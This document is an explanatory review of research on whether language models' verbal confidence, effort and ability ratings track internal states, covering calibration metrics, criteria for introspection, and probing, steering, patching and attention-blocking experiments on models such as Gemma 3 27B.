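# Do language models' ratings of their own confidence, effort and ability reflect their internal states?

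## What is a self-rating, and when does it reflect an internal state?

A self-rating is a number or category that a language model outputs when prompted to rate itself, for example on its confidence in an answer, the effort a task took, or its ability at that kind of task. Developers like self-ratings because they are easy to collect and work on any model that outputs text, including commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Most research concerns verbal confidence, which is the model's rating of how likely its answer is to be correct. A newer and smaller body of research examines where self-ratings come from and whether they correspond to anything inside the model.

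Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model outputs "Canberra". The user then asks how confident it is, from 0 to 100, and the model outputs "90".

Different processes could produce that 90. It might depend on a signal in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally for each piece of text) about this particular answer, which would have been weaker if the model had answered "Sydney". It might instead depend only on the kind of question. Questions about capitals are short, common and mostly easy, so a model could output 90 for every one of them without evaluating "Canberra" at all. Or the model might tend to output high round numbers after almost any question.

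Language models often reuse a few confidence values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six recent models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and got only 79% of those right. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the ratings stayed bunched near the top. This looks more like a preference for certain tokens than a considered use of the scale.

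Overconfidence can also be specific to numerical ratings. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories that left a question unsettled. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue one. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it could answer in words ("it might be"), but it gave the maximum rating in 80% of them when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The uncertainty it expressed in words was mostly missing from its ratings, though this result comes from one small model with its reasoning mode off.

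The numbers also don't behave like probabilities. A model's confidence ratings for the four options of a multiple-choice question should add up to 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the average total ranged from roughly 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the conversation presented the answers as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when it presented them as the user's.

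The possibility that a rating comes from how the question looks is harder to rule out, because hard questions often look hard and such ratings are therefore partly right. In a footnote to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) raised the worry that a model trained to predict whether it can answer a question may be learning how hard the question is in general. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) measures the effect of such shortcuts and concludes that, after controlling for them, the model's own contribution to predicting its errors is much smaller than earlier work had reported.

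A rating influenced by the habit or the shortcut can still carry information about the answer. A model that outputs 95 after good answers and 90 after bad ones has a strong habit of giving high ratings, but its ratings still vary with the quality of its answers.

### How a model produces the number

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which assign each token position a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so later layers can use it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Much of the later evidence concerns Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers.

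Language models move information between positions through attention, and each position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that contains, in order, the question, the model's answer, a line break, the instructions for rating, and the word "Confidence" followed by a colon. The line break is at the post-answer position, and the colon is at the rating position, the last token before the model outputs its rating. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but nothing about a rating, so any confidence signal there cannot be a response to the request.

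To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the last position by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, or logit, *z* for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A language model outputs the most probable next token or samples one according to its predicted probabilities. It produces an answer such as "Canberra" and a confidence rating such as "90" in the same way. A transformer has no separate component that measures confidence and supplies the rating. A signal about the answer can affect the rating only by reaching the rating position through the residual stream and attention, and raising the logit of one number relative to the others.

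### Verbal and log-probability confidence

Researchers can also use these probabilities to measure confidence without asking the model for a rating. Suppose the model outputs "Canberra" as two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This product tends to be lower for longer answers, so researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead and convert the result back to a probability, which here gives 0.85. Log-probability confidence is any measure of confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

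Token probability measures something slightly different from the chance of being right. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so that each scores low though both are correct. A false statement can also score high. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the last but the claim is false. Verbal confidence is about the claim rather than its wording, but it can be much further off. In the audit *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average verbal confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy.

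A hybrid of the two is to show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and measure the probability of the token "True". Like verbal confidence, this involves asking the model a question, but the measurement comes from the logits rather than from a number the model writes.

Researchers most often ask models to state their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100. Kumaran and colleagues mainly use ten labelled classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) through "Less than even" and "Better than even" to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Each label begins with a different token so that they can track the whole rating in the logits at a single position. They also use a bare 0 to 9 scale. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) has the model complete a task and then rate itself from 1 to 10 on seven dimensions, including effort and ability. Confidence always comes last so that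 it can't influence the other ratings. The paper doesn't define "effort" or "ability", so the ratings depend partly on how the model interprets those words by default.

These formats can give different results. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a 0 to 100 rating, a set of labels, and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass scores 0, so answering scores better on average only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. If all three formats measured one stable quantity, they should rank questions in much the same order. The study concludes that verbal confidence varies with the format and is not a stable property of the model. Dai and Wang found a milder effect. A 0 to 20 scale separated right from wrong answers more efficiently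 than a 0 to 100 scale in every model they tried.

The earliest studies used models that are now obsolete. In 2022 Lin, Hilton and Evans, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions to output a confidence matching its success rate on each type of question. The ratings stayed moderately accurate on new types. To check that the model had not just learned that big numbers are hard, the researchers built a simple predictor from the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It did clearly worse than the model on one test set (a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.127) and barely worse on the other (0.297 against 0.290). The same year, Kadavath and colleagues used the "True" token method on models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger models judged their own answers better. In 2023 Tian, Mitchell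 and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, reported that chat models further trained on human feedback, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, often output confidence that fitted their accuracy better than the frequency of the answer among ten repeated samples did. Xiong and colleagues, however, found that the ratings they collected were mostly multiples of 5 between 80 and 100, well above the models' accuracy.

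### Calibrated and informative are different things

"Fitted their accuracy" covers two properties that often come apart. A rating is calibrated if, among answers rated 80, about 80% are correct. It is informative if correct answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. Here are five answers, three of them correct, with three imaginary ways of rating them:

| Answer | Correct? | Always 60 | 98 or 93 | Spread out |
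|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 60 | 98 | 95 |
| 2 | yes | 60 | 98 | 95 |
| 3 | yes | 60 | 98 | 65 |
| 4 | no | 60 | 93 | 65 |
| 5 | no | 60 | 93 | 15 |
| **ECE** | | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the ratings into bins (here 0 to 10, 10 to 20 and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

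ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The constant rating of 60 puts every answer in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the error is zero. The ratings of 98 and 93 also share a bin, but their average is 0.96 and accuracy is still 0.60, so the error is 0.36. The spread-out ratings occupy three bins, with gaps between confidence and accuracy of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15. Weighted by each bin's share of the answers, the gaps become 0.02, 0.06 and 0.03, which add up to an error of 0.11.

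AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. It is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer has the higher rating, with a tie counting half. There are six such pairs here. The constant rating ties in all six, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance. With ratings of 98 for correct answers and 93 for wrong ones, the correct answer is rated higher in every pair, so the AUROC is 1. With the spread-out ratings, the correct answer is rated higher in five pairs and tied in one, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

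The Brier score is the average squared difference between the rating, as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The score depends on both calibration and informativeness, but here the constant 60 scores better than the 98s and 93s, even though it contains no information about individual answers and they separate right from wrong perfectly. A user could correct for the miscalibration by reading 93 as "wrong", but no reinterpretation of the constant would show which answers are wrong. Tian and colleagues make the same point against ECE, which gives a perfect score to a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50%.

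AUROC is therefore more useful than calibration for judging whether ratings reflect an internal state. Badly calibrated ratings may still depend on an internal signal that the model distorts when converting it to a number. If the ratings never vary, there are no differences between them to trace to an internal state.

Real models show the same split in weaker form. With the ten labelled classes, Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.06 and an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen 2.5 7B, against 0.12 and 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, so the smaller model was better calibrated but its ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Dai and Wang's tests, the best of the six models, GPT-5.2, had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.88, so even ratings concentrated on two or three round numbers can separate right from wrong fairly well. Ratings can also do badly on both measures, as in *Distilling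 Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), which describes small models whose ratings are close to the maximum and separate right from wrong at about the level of chance.

### When a report counts as introspective

A high AUROC does not show which process produced the ratings, because ratings based on surface features of the questions could also achieve one. Some researchers have therefore tried to define what a genuine report on an internal state would require.

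In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do; it had most likely reproduced the way human writers talk about their work. They then asked it to write a sentence and judge whether its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. The model was sometimes right, and its answer was causally linked to the temperature, because a high temperature makes the sentence odd and the model bases its judgment on that oddness. They count this as a minimal form of introspection.

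Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, would not. His four criteria are stricter, and later work such as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has adopted them:

- Accuracy. The description must be true of the model's state.
- Grounding. The description must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because training taught it the phrase fails here.
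- Internality. The influence must not run through text the model has already output. This excludes the temperature case.
- Metacognitive representation. The model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and not merely translate the state into words. Lindsey's example is a model whose neurons are artificially stimulated to favour the word "love". Asked what it is thinking about, it begins "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and the stimulation supplies "love". The sentence is true, but no recognition came before it.

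Lindsey concedes that his own experiments offer only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

Applied to the "90" after "Canberra", the criteria run into a difficulty. "How likely is your answer to be correct?" is on its face a question about Australia. A model could answer it by evaluating whether Canberra is the capital, with no reference to itself, and produce an excellent rating. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, press the general point. Every output of a language model depends on its activations, including its verdict on whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. In their words, a state that "merely covaries" with another is not thereby about it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. It would be accurate, and causally connected to the right thing, without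 monitoring anything as such. (They also require that the report draw on information unavailable from the input alone, a condition known as privileged access.)

We need to distinguish three claims about self-ratings. The weakest is that the rating predicts success. We can determine whether this is true from outputs alone, using AUROC and the other measures. Bhattacharyya and colleagues make only this claim about ratings of effort and ability, and state that they remain agnostic about the mechanism.

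A stronger claim is that the rating depends on an identifiable internal signal. Every rating depends on activations somehow, so this claim is informative only if researchers can identify a particular pattern of activations, say what it tracks, and show that changing it changes the rating. This requires probes, which decode quantities from activations, and interventions, which alter them. A rating that closely follows an internal signal could still be inaccurate, because the signal itself could predict the truth poorly.

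The strongest claim about a self-rating is that the model represents its own state, rather than just having a state that affects its output. Singh and colleagues argue that accuracy, however high, cannot establish this, because a direct causal pathway from the state to the rating could produce the same ratings as a real self-monitoring mechanism. Establishing it would require experiments in which the two mechanisms produce different ratings, and ultimately evidence about the model's internal organisation.

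## How do probes and interventions test a self-rating?

A probe or an intervention needs more data than the single question the model answered with "Canberra" and a confidence rating of 90, so researchers run the model on hundreds or thousands of trivia questions and save its rating and activations each time. In most of their tests, Kumaran and colleagues compare the line break after the answer (the post-answer position) with the colon just before the rating (the rating position).

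### Decoding the rating with a probe

A linear probe needs two things from each question: the residual stream vector h at a chosen layer and position, and the rating c that the model went on to give. The probe predicts the rating as w·h + b, where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. In a large model h has thousands of entries, so with a few thousand questions an ordinary regression could fit the ratings almost perfectly by coincidence. Ridge regression makes this harder by penalising large weights. It chooses w and b to minimise

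Σ_i (c_i − w·h_i − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where a larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, try a wide range of values for λ and keep the one that predicts best on a separate validation set.

The score that matters comes from questions left out of the probe's training. Kumaran and colleagues divide 3,000 trivia questions into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. Suppose that h had only two entries and that training produced w = (0.2, −0.1) and b = 0.5. Three new questions might then come out like this, with ratings as fractions:

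| h | Probe's prediction | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 | 0.3 |

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in ratings that the probe accounts for. In this example, the squared errors add up to 0.015 and the squared distances of the ratings from their average of 0.6 add up to 0.18, so R² is 1 − 0.015/0.18, or about 0.92. A probe that always predicted the average would score 0.

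For a yes-or-no target, such as whether "Canberra" is correct, researchers use logistic regression, which converts the same weighted sum into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). They score these probabilities by AUROC. A probe for correctness tests something different from a probe for the rating, since the activations might separate right from wrong answers very well while the rating depends on something else.

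A high R² at the line break, before any request for a rating, would be evidence for an internal signal, and an R² near zero would be evidence against one. Even then, there could be a signal that a weighted sum can't detect.

There is a simpler way to get a direction, which is to subtract averages. Researchers average the activations over high-confidence cases, H, and over low-confidence cases, L, and take the difference:

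v = μ(H) − μ(L)

The score of a new case is then h·v. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) uses probes built this way for four affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) and compares them with models' ratings of those states from 0 to 9. It also divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance within the two groups, because in Gemma 3 a single coordinate accounts for much of the variance and can otherwise dominate the direction. Martorell and Bianchi choose the layer where the probe best separates 40 texts kept out of training. They note that the separation measured at that layer is optimistic because they used the same texts to choose it.

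### What else could explain a good probe?

A probe can score well because the probe itself has learned the task, even if the model does nothing of the kind. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They worked on grammar, where a probe might predict whether a word is a noun or a verb. For the control they gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, and trained the same kind of probe on those. Since the labels are random, only the probe can have learned them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

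selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that if a probe's selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe has used relevant structure or spurious features.

Shuffling labels only within groups makes the check more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

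For trivia, the equivalent would be to shuffle the ratings within each topic, such as capitals or sport. A probe that had learned only that questions about capitals get high ratings would do as well on the shuffled ratings as on the real ones.

Even a selective probe might be decoding something familiar. The model assigned a probability to "Canberra" when it produced it, and the activations may simply carry that number forward. Variance partitioning tests this by fitting three regressions that predict the rating: one from the log-probabilities, one from the activations, and one from both together. The part that belongs to the activations alone is

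R²_unique = R²_both − R²_log-probabilities

Suppose the log-probabilities alone give an R² of 0.15, the activations alone 0.45, and both together 0.50. Then 0.35 of the variation is unique to the activations, 0.05 is unique to the log-probabilities, and 0.10 is shared. If both together had given only 0.16, the activations would have added almost nothing to the log-probabilities, and the rating would look like a restatement of token probability.

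The result depends heavily on what goes into the baseline. Kumaran and colleagues use six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance across tokens, and the values for the first and last token. It is therefore hard to argue that they chose a weak baseline. But the regressions are linear, so a curved relationship between log-probability and rating could be counted as variance that only the activations explain. The baseline also contains nothing about the question. If the model gives high ratings on all short questions about capitals, that habit will be counted the same way.

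### Steering

Probes only show correlations. Steering changes the activations directly, by adding a direction while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength. With "Canberra" still in the prompt, a positive α should raise the rating above 90 and a negative α should lower it, with larger magnitudes changing it more. If the rating doesn't change, either the model doesn't use that direction at that layer and position, or α was too small.

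Building v takes the most work, because any difference between the high and low cases ends up in it. Kumaran and colleagues subtract the average activations of 25 "No chance" cases from those of 25 "Almost certain" cases. They use only questions that the model got right, because v might otherwise separate correct answers from wrong ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which studies when models decline to answer multiple-choice questions, also balances the options the model chose, so that none makes up more than 28% of either group. If the confident cases had mostly been answers of "1", adding v would have pushed the model towards answering "1".

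Miao and Ungar ask each question with 11 prompts that call for different levels of confidence. For each question, they subtract the average activations for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then average these differences across questions. Topic and difficulty cancel out because each subtraction compares responses to the same question.

Studies also add v at very different strengths. Kumaran and colleagues scale v to 3% of the length of the residual stream vector and multiply it by 2 or 5, so they add at most 15% of that length. Miao and Ungar scale v to the full average length and use an α of up to 0.75, so they add up to 75%, five times as much. At that strength, they raised Mistral 7B's average confidence on trivia questions from 56 to 94.5, or lowered it to 34.5.

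Adding any vector of that size might disturb the rating, so researchers repeat the experiment with random directions of equal length. When Martorell and Bianchi steered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model along the focus direction from negative to positive, the focus rating changed by 2.77 points, and none of 20 random directions changed it by more than 0.70. In the 1-billion-parameter version, steering along the interest direction raised the interest rating by 0.70 points, but random directions changed it by up to 3.83. For three of the four ratings in the smaller model, at least 11 of the 20 random directions changed the rating more than its own direction did.

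In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) measure each steering effect in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. They count only effects more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average.

Random vectors are a weak control because they don't resemble the difference between two groups of real activations. A stricter control shuffles the "high" and "low" labels before subtracting the averages. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) uses both controls to test whether low confidence makes a model give up its answer when the prompt contains a cue to change it. In three of the four usable comparisons, the confidence direction affected this caving more than either control did, but it also moved confidence further. Per unit of confidence moved, a control changed caving at least as much as the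 confidence direction did in three of the four cases by one measure and in all four by another. A test of what confidence does therefore has to account for how far each vector moves confidence, as well as matching the vectors' lengths.

The rating scale can also hide an effect, because on a scale from 0 to 9, an answer already rated 8 can rise by only one point. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a confidence direction with a direction for committing to an answer. Averaged over all answers, upward steering made the two look more alike than they are, because answers that started with high ratings had little room to rise. The difference was clear with downward steering, where the confidence direction moved the rating by more than 2 points at almost every starting level, and the commitment direction by less than 1.

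### Is it the signal or the disturbance?

As a control, Kumaran and colleagues repeat their interventions at the token immediately after the line break, which also has access to the question and the answer. If steering changes the rating at the line break but not one token later, general disruption is a poor explanation for the change. They use a colon earlier in the rating instructions as a second control position for steering.

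Another check is whether the altered activations still resemble ones the model produces on its own. If they are very different, they might make later layers behave in ways unrelated to confidence. Kumaran and colleagues compare each altered vector with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and by the ratio of their lengths. They compare both measures with the normal variation between questions. At the smaller steering strength, the cosine similarity at the line break was 0.999, within the natural range of 0.998 to 1.000 (the 5th to 95th percentile). At the larger strength, it was 0.992 to 0.994, below that range, although their text describes all the interventions as within it.

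This probably doesn't overturn their result, because the weaker steering passed the check, and the stronger steering shifted activations about as far at the control token without changing the rating. But cosine similarity is an especially insensitive measure for Gemma 3. Martorell and Bianchi note that one coordinate dominates in that model, so two vectors can have a cosine near 1 and still differ in most of their other entries.

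### Patching, ablation and swaps

Patching asks whether the activations at one position are enough to bring back a rating that the researchers have destroyed. Kumaran and colleagues first run the model normally and save its activations. Then they run it again with the answer corrupted: they replace the input vectors for "Canberra" with averages taken from 100 other questions, so the model no longer has a specific answer to evaluate, and its confidence collapses. In a third run they keep the corruption but put the saved vector back at one position and one layer. The measure is

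recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) × 100%

If the rating is 0.95 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 in the patched run, recovery is 50%. The experiment includes only answers with high confidence ratings, because a low rating has little room to fall.

High recovery at the line break would mean that the vector there is at least partly sufficient to produce the original rating. Near-zero recovery at the next token would show that the effect depends on which vector is restored. At layer 25 of Gemma, recovery was 24.3% at the line break and −1.4% at the next token.

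Many ratings don't change even when the model becomes less sure of them, so researchers also track the logit difference, which is the logit of the original rating minus the average logit of the alternatives. This difference can fall a long way before another rating overtakes the original, so it reveals effects too small to change the output.

Ablation instead tests whether a position is necessary. Kumaran and colleagues keep the answer unchanged and replace the vector at the line break with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence cases, which removes whatever was specific to "Canberra". They predict only that the rating should become less stable. They warn against expecting a medium rating, since the average of the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not represent "mediocre".

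Ablating a position shows that it contributes to the rating if the rating is disrupted. A position may still matter when ablating it has no effect, because the model may have the same information elsewhere. This seems to have happened in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering. Patching at the post-answer position restored confidence, but ablating that position had no effect. Probes could also decode confidence from the end of the reasoning text, which the ablation had left intact.

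Neither test shows that the vector at the line break holds confidence. It might hold the answer, which later layers might evaluate afresh once patching has restored it. The researchers test this with swaps. They take the vector at the line break from one question (the donor) and insert it into the run for another (the recipient), without changing the recipient's question or answer. If the vector carries confidence, the rating for "Canberra" should drop when the donor is a question whose answer the model rated "No chance".

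Inserting a vector from an unrelated question will disrupt the model somewhat whatever the donor's confidence, so the controls are swaps between cases of the same confidence. Suppose that confident recipients have an average rating of 0.90, which falls to 0.86 with confident donors and to 0.60 with unconfident ones. Of the 0.30 drop with unconfident donors, 0.04 comes from the swap itself and 0.26 from the donors' low confidence, or something that goes with it. Kumaran and colleagues use the same recipients in both conditions and match donors to recipients on question and answer length.

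Unconfident donors are likely to come from harder questions, and the design does not match donors on difficulty. A swap could therefore transfer a signal that the question is obscure rather than a signal that the answer looks wrong. Comparing donors with equally hard questions but different ratings would help to separate the two.

### Blocking the route

Attention blocking tests how information gets from one position to another. In each layer, a position t receives a weighted sum of information from earlier positions s, with attention weights a_ts. Researchers set a_ts to zero for a chosen pair of positions in every attention head across a range of layers, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

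Two theories about the 90 make different predictions. If the model works out its confidence only when asked, the colon has to draw on the question and on "Canberra", so blocking those connections should disrupt the rating. If the model has already formed a confidence signal at the line break, blocking the colon's access to the question and answer should have little effect on the rating, and blocking its access to the line break should have more. Kumaran and colleagues block 12 consecutive layers at a time and move this window through the model, which also shows roughly at which layers the information travels. As a control, they block the colon's access to the token after the line break.

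If blocking a route disrupts the ratings, that is good evidence that the route carries information, but a lack of disruption is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since the information may have crossed before the blocked layers or travelled by another route. Kumaran and colleagues found that blocking the direct connection between the line break and the colon had no effect when the prompt contained the full list of confidence classes, which put more than a hundred tokens between them. Blocking the same connection did have an effect when they cut the instructions down to a few words. Even with the long prompt, blocking every later token from attending to the line break disrupted the ratings, as one would expect if the signal had been passing through the tokens in between.

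### Information the model doesn't use

Kumaran and colleagues' probes could also decode confidence at the control positions, including the token after the line break, where steering and patching had no effect. This can happen because attention copies information to many positions, and the residual stream keeps a lot that no later layer uses. A probe trained to predict the rating will use any of this information.

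The obvious remedy is to delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's output changes. For a direction w of length 1, the deletion is

h′ = h − (h·w)w

which removes the part of h that lies along w. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that this test fails in both directions. Imagine that the activations store the same value twice, as h = (y, y), and that the probe happens to use the first entry. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can recover y perfectly from the second entry. If the model also uses the first entry, its performance collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses the second, nothing happens, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model never needed y.

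Jiang's experiments used models trained on simple tracking tasks, such as counting how deeply brackets are nested. After the direction used by the original probe was deleted, a newly trained probe could still decode the information as accurately in every case tested. However, the deletion reduced the model's own accuracy by close to a third in one case and by only 0.02% in another.

To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang deletes one direction after another until no linear probe beats chance, and compares the damage with that from deleting an equal number of random directions. The model that had lost 0.02% now lost almost all its accuracy. Full deletion reduced the two pretrained models' accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, against less than 3% for random directions. In every pretrained model, the layer where a probe worked best came several layers after the one where deletion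 did the most damage, so the peak of a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where the model uses a quantity. The procedure would not remove information stored in a nonlinear form.

Kumaran and colleagues replace the whole vector at the line break, which also replaces any second copy of the information within that vector. Copies at other positions remain, and later layers can collect the information again from the answer tokens.

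### Steering the number instead of the state

A steering effect can be real, specific and larger than that of any random direction, and still reveal nothing about confidence. If a researcher adds αv at the end of the last layer, just before the unembedding matrix, the logit of token i changes by about

Δz_i = α(u_i · v)

where u_i is that token's row in the matrix (this ignores a rescaling step just before it). Suppose that a model is torn between rating "Canberra" 5 and rating it 9, with equal logits. A vector that raises the logit of "9" by 1 and lowers that of "5" by 1 makes "9" about seven times as likely as "5". The rating goes up, but nothing about the model's evaluation of Canberra has changed. Patching has the same weakness at the rating position, where restoring a late vector brings back the original rating almost by definition.

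Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found a clear case of this in mathematics. They trained steering vectors to improve a model's reasoning, and the one for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half the gap to full training. It mainly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt produced about three quarters of the gain. One can easily see which tokens a vector favours most by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) does this across layers and finds that vectors near the output favour particular words, while those in the middle layers can work well without such a concentrated preference.

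Miao and Ungar's steering results are open to this objection. They contrast prompts that ask the same question but call for different levels of confidence, so their vector may largely represent an upcoming high number. They also add the vector while the model is producing the rating, in layer 21 of 28 for Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 24 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B. The rating moved roughly in proportion to α, but it would do so whether the vector represents confidence or an upcoming high number.

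Steering at the line break is more convincing because the vector isn't added where the model chooses the rating, so it can have an effect only if later positions draw on it. Martorell and Bianchi tried something similar with affective ratings in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Steering only the conversation before the rating question barely changed three of the four ratings, while steering from the question onwards reproduced most or all of the effect. They also acknowledge that a probe applied just before the rating may partly detect the rating the model is about to give.

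A further test is whether steering also changes behaviour that depends on the state, as it should if it changes the state and not just the rating. Kocielnik and colleagues steered four models with directions built from descriptions of personality, including the traits of a risk-taker. The steering changed the models' descriptions of themselves on questionnaires by more than the random-direction threshold in 31 of 40 tests, but it didn't change their choices in two gambling-like tasks by more than the threshold in any of 40 tests.

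## When and where does a model form its verbal confidence?

When a model rates its confidence in the answer "Canberra" as 90, it might work out that number only once the prompt asks for it, or it might have mostly worked it out before then. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran et al., ICML 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find out which. Most of its experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions from TriviaQA, about 77% of which the model answered correctly.

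They compare two hypotheses. Under just-in-time computation, the model evaluates its answer only when it reaches the colon at the end of the prompt, using attention to read the question and the answer. Under cached retrieval, the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete and stores the result in the residual stream next to the answer. Attention later carries that result to the colon.

Both hypotheses predict that steering at the colon will change the rating, but their predictions differ for the line break after the answer. If the model computes confidence just in time, the line break may carry information about the answer, but it has no confidence signal to steer, so steering there should not change the rating. If the model has stored its confidence there, steering should change the rating, and at earlier layers than at the colon.

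### Why the line break is a clean test

The line break can draw only on earlier tokens, so its vector would be the same whether the next line asked for a confidence rating, asked for a French translation, or didn't exist.

The rating prompt slightly weakens the test because it opens by announcing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier. A model trained on conversations may have learned that such an opening often leads to a question about whether the answer is good.

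The answers also came from an earlier run, in which the confidence instructions stood at the start of the prompt. Only the text of the answers carried over to the main experiments, so those instructions can't have affected the line break directly. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a transformer computes the same vector for a token whether it has just produced the answer or is reading it back, but this is true only if all the earlier text is the same too, and here it wasn't. So the experiments directly show only what happens when Gemma rereads its own answer, though it would be surprising if the model did something completely different while answering an ordinary question.

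### Steering, patching, ablation and swaps

The table shows the layers, out of Gemma's 62, at which each intervention had its main effect.

| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Colon before the rating | Token after the line break (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 21–25 | 30–35 | no effect |
| Patching | 25 | after 30 | no effect |
| Ablation | 25 | after 30 | no effect |
| Swaps | 26 | later than 26 | no effect |

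In every row, the line break matters at earlier layers than the colon does, as one would expect if the model stored a signal at the line break and moved it to the colon at around layer 30. This order alone is fairly weak evidence, because anything the colon receives from an earlier token must have been present at that token in an earlier layer. The comparison with the control token is more informative, because changing that token had no effect.

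Kumaran and colleagues steered the model on 200 questions at each layer and position, half with ratings from the top three confidence classes and half from the bottom three. The average rating was 0.55 before steering. Adding the high-confidence direction at the line break raised the average, and subtracting that direction lowered it. Steering at an earlier colon, inside the rating instructions, had no effect. To check whether the direction might represent cautious wording rather than confidence, they had GPT-4o-mini search the answers for words such as "maybe" and "probably", and it found none.

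Steering also worked at the last token of the answer, though not at the first. Most later experiments leave out the last answer token because, although it may carry a confidence signal, it is also part of the answer, so changing it could change what the model is evaluating. That is a sensible reason to focus on the line break, but the line break may not be the first or only place where the signal appears.

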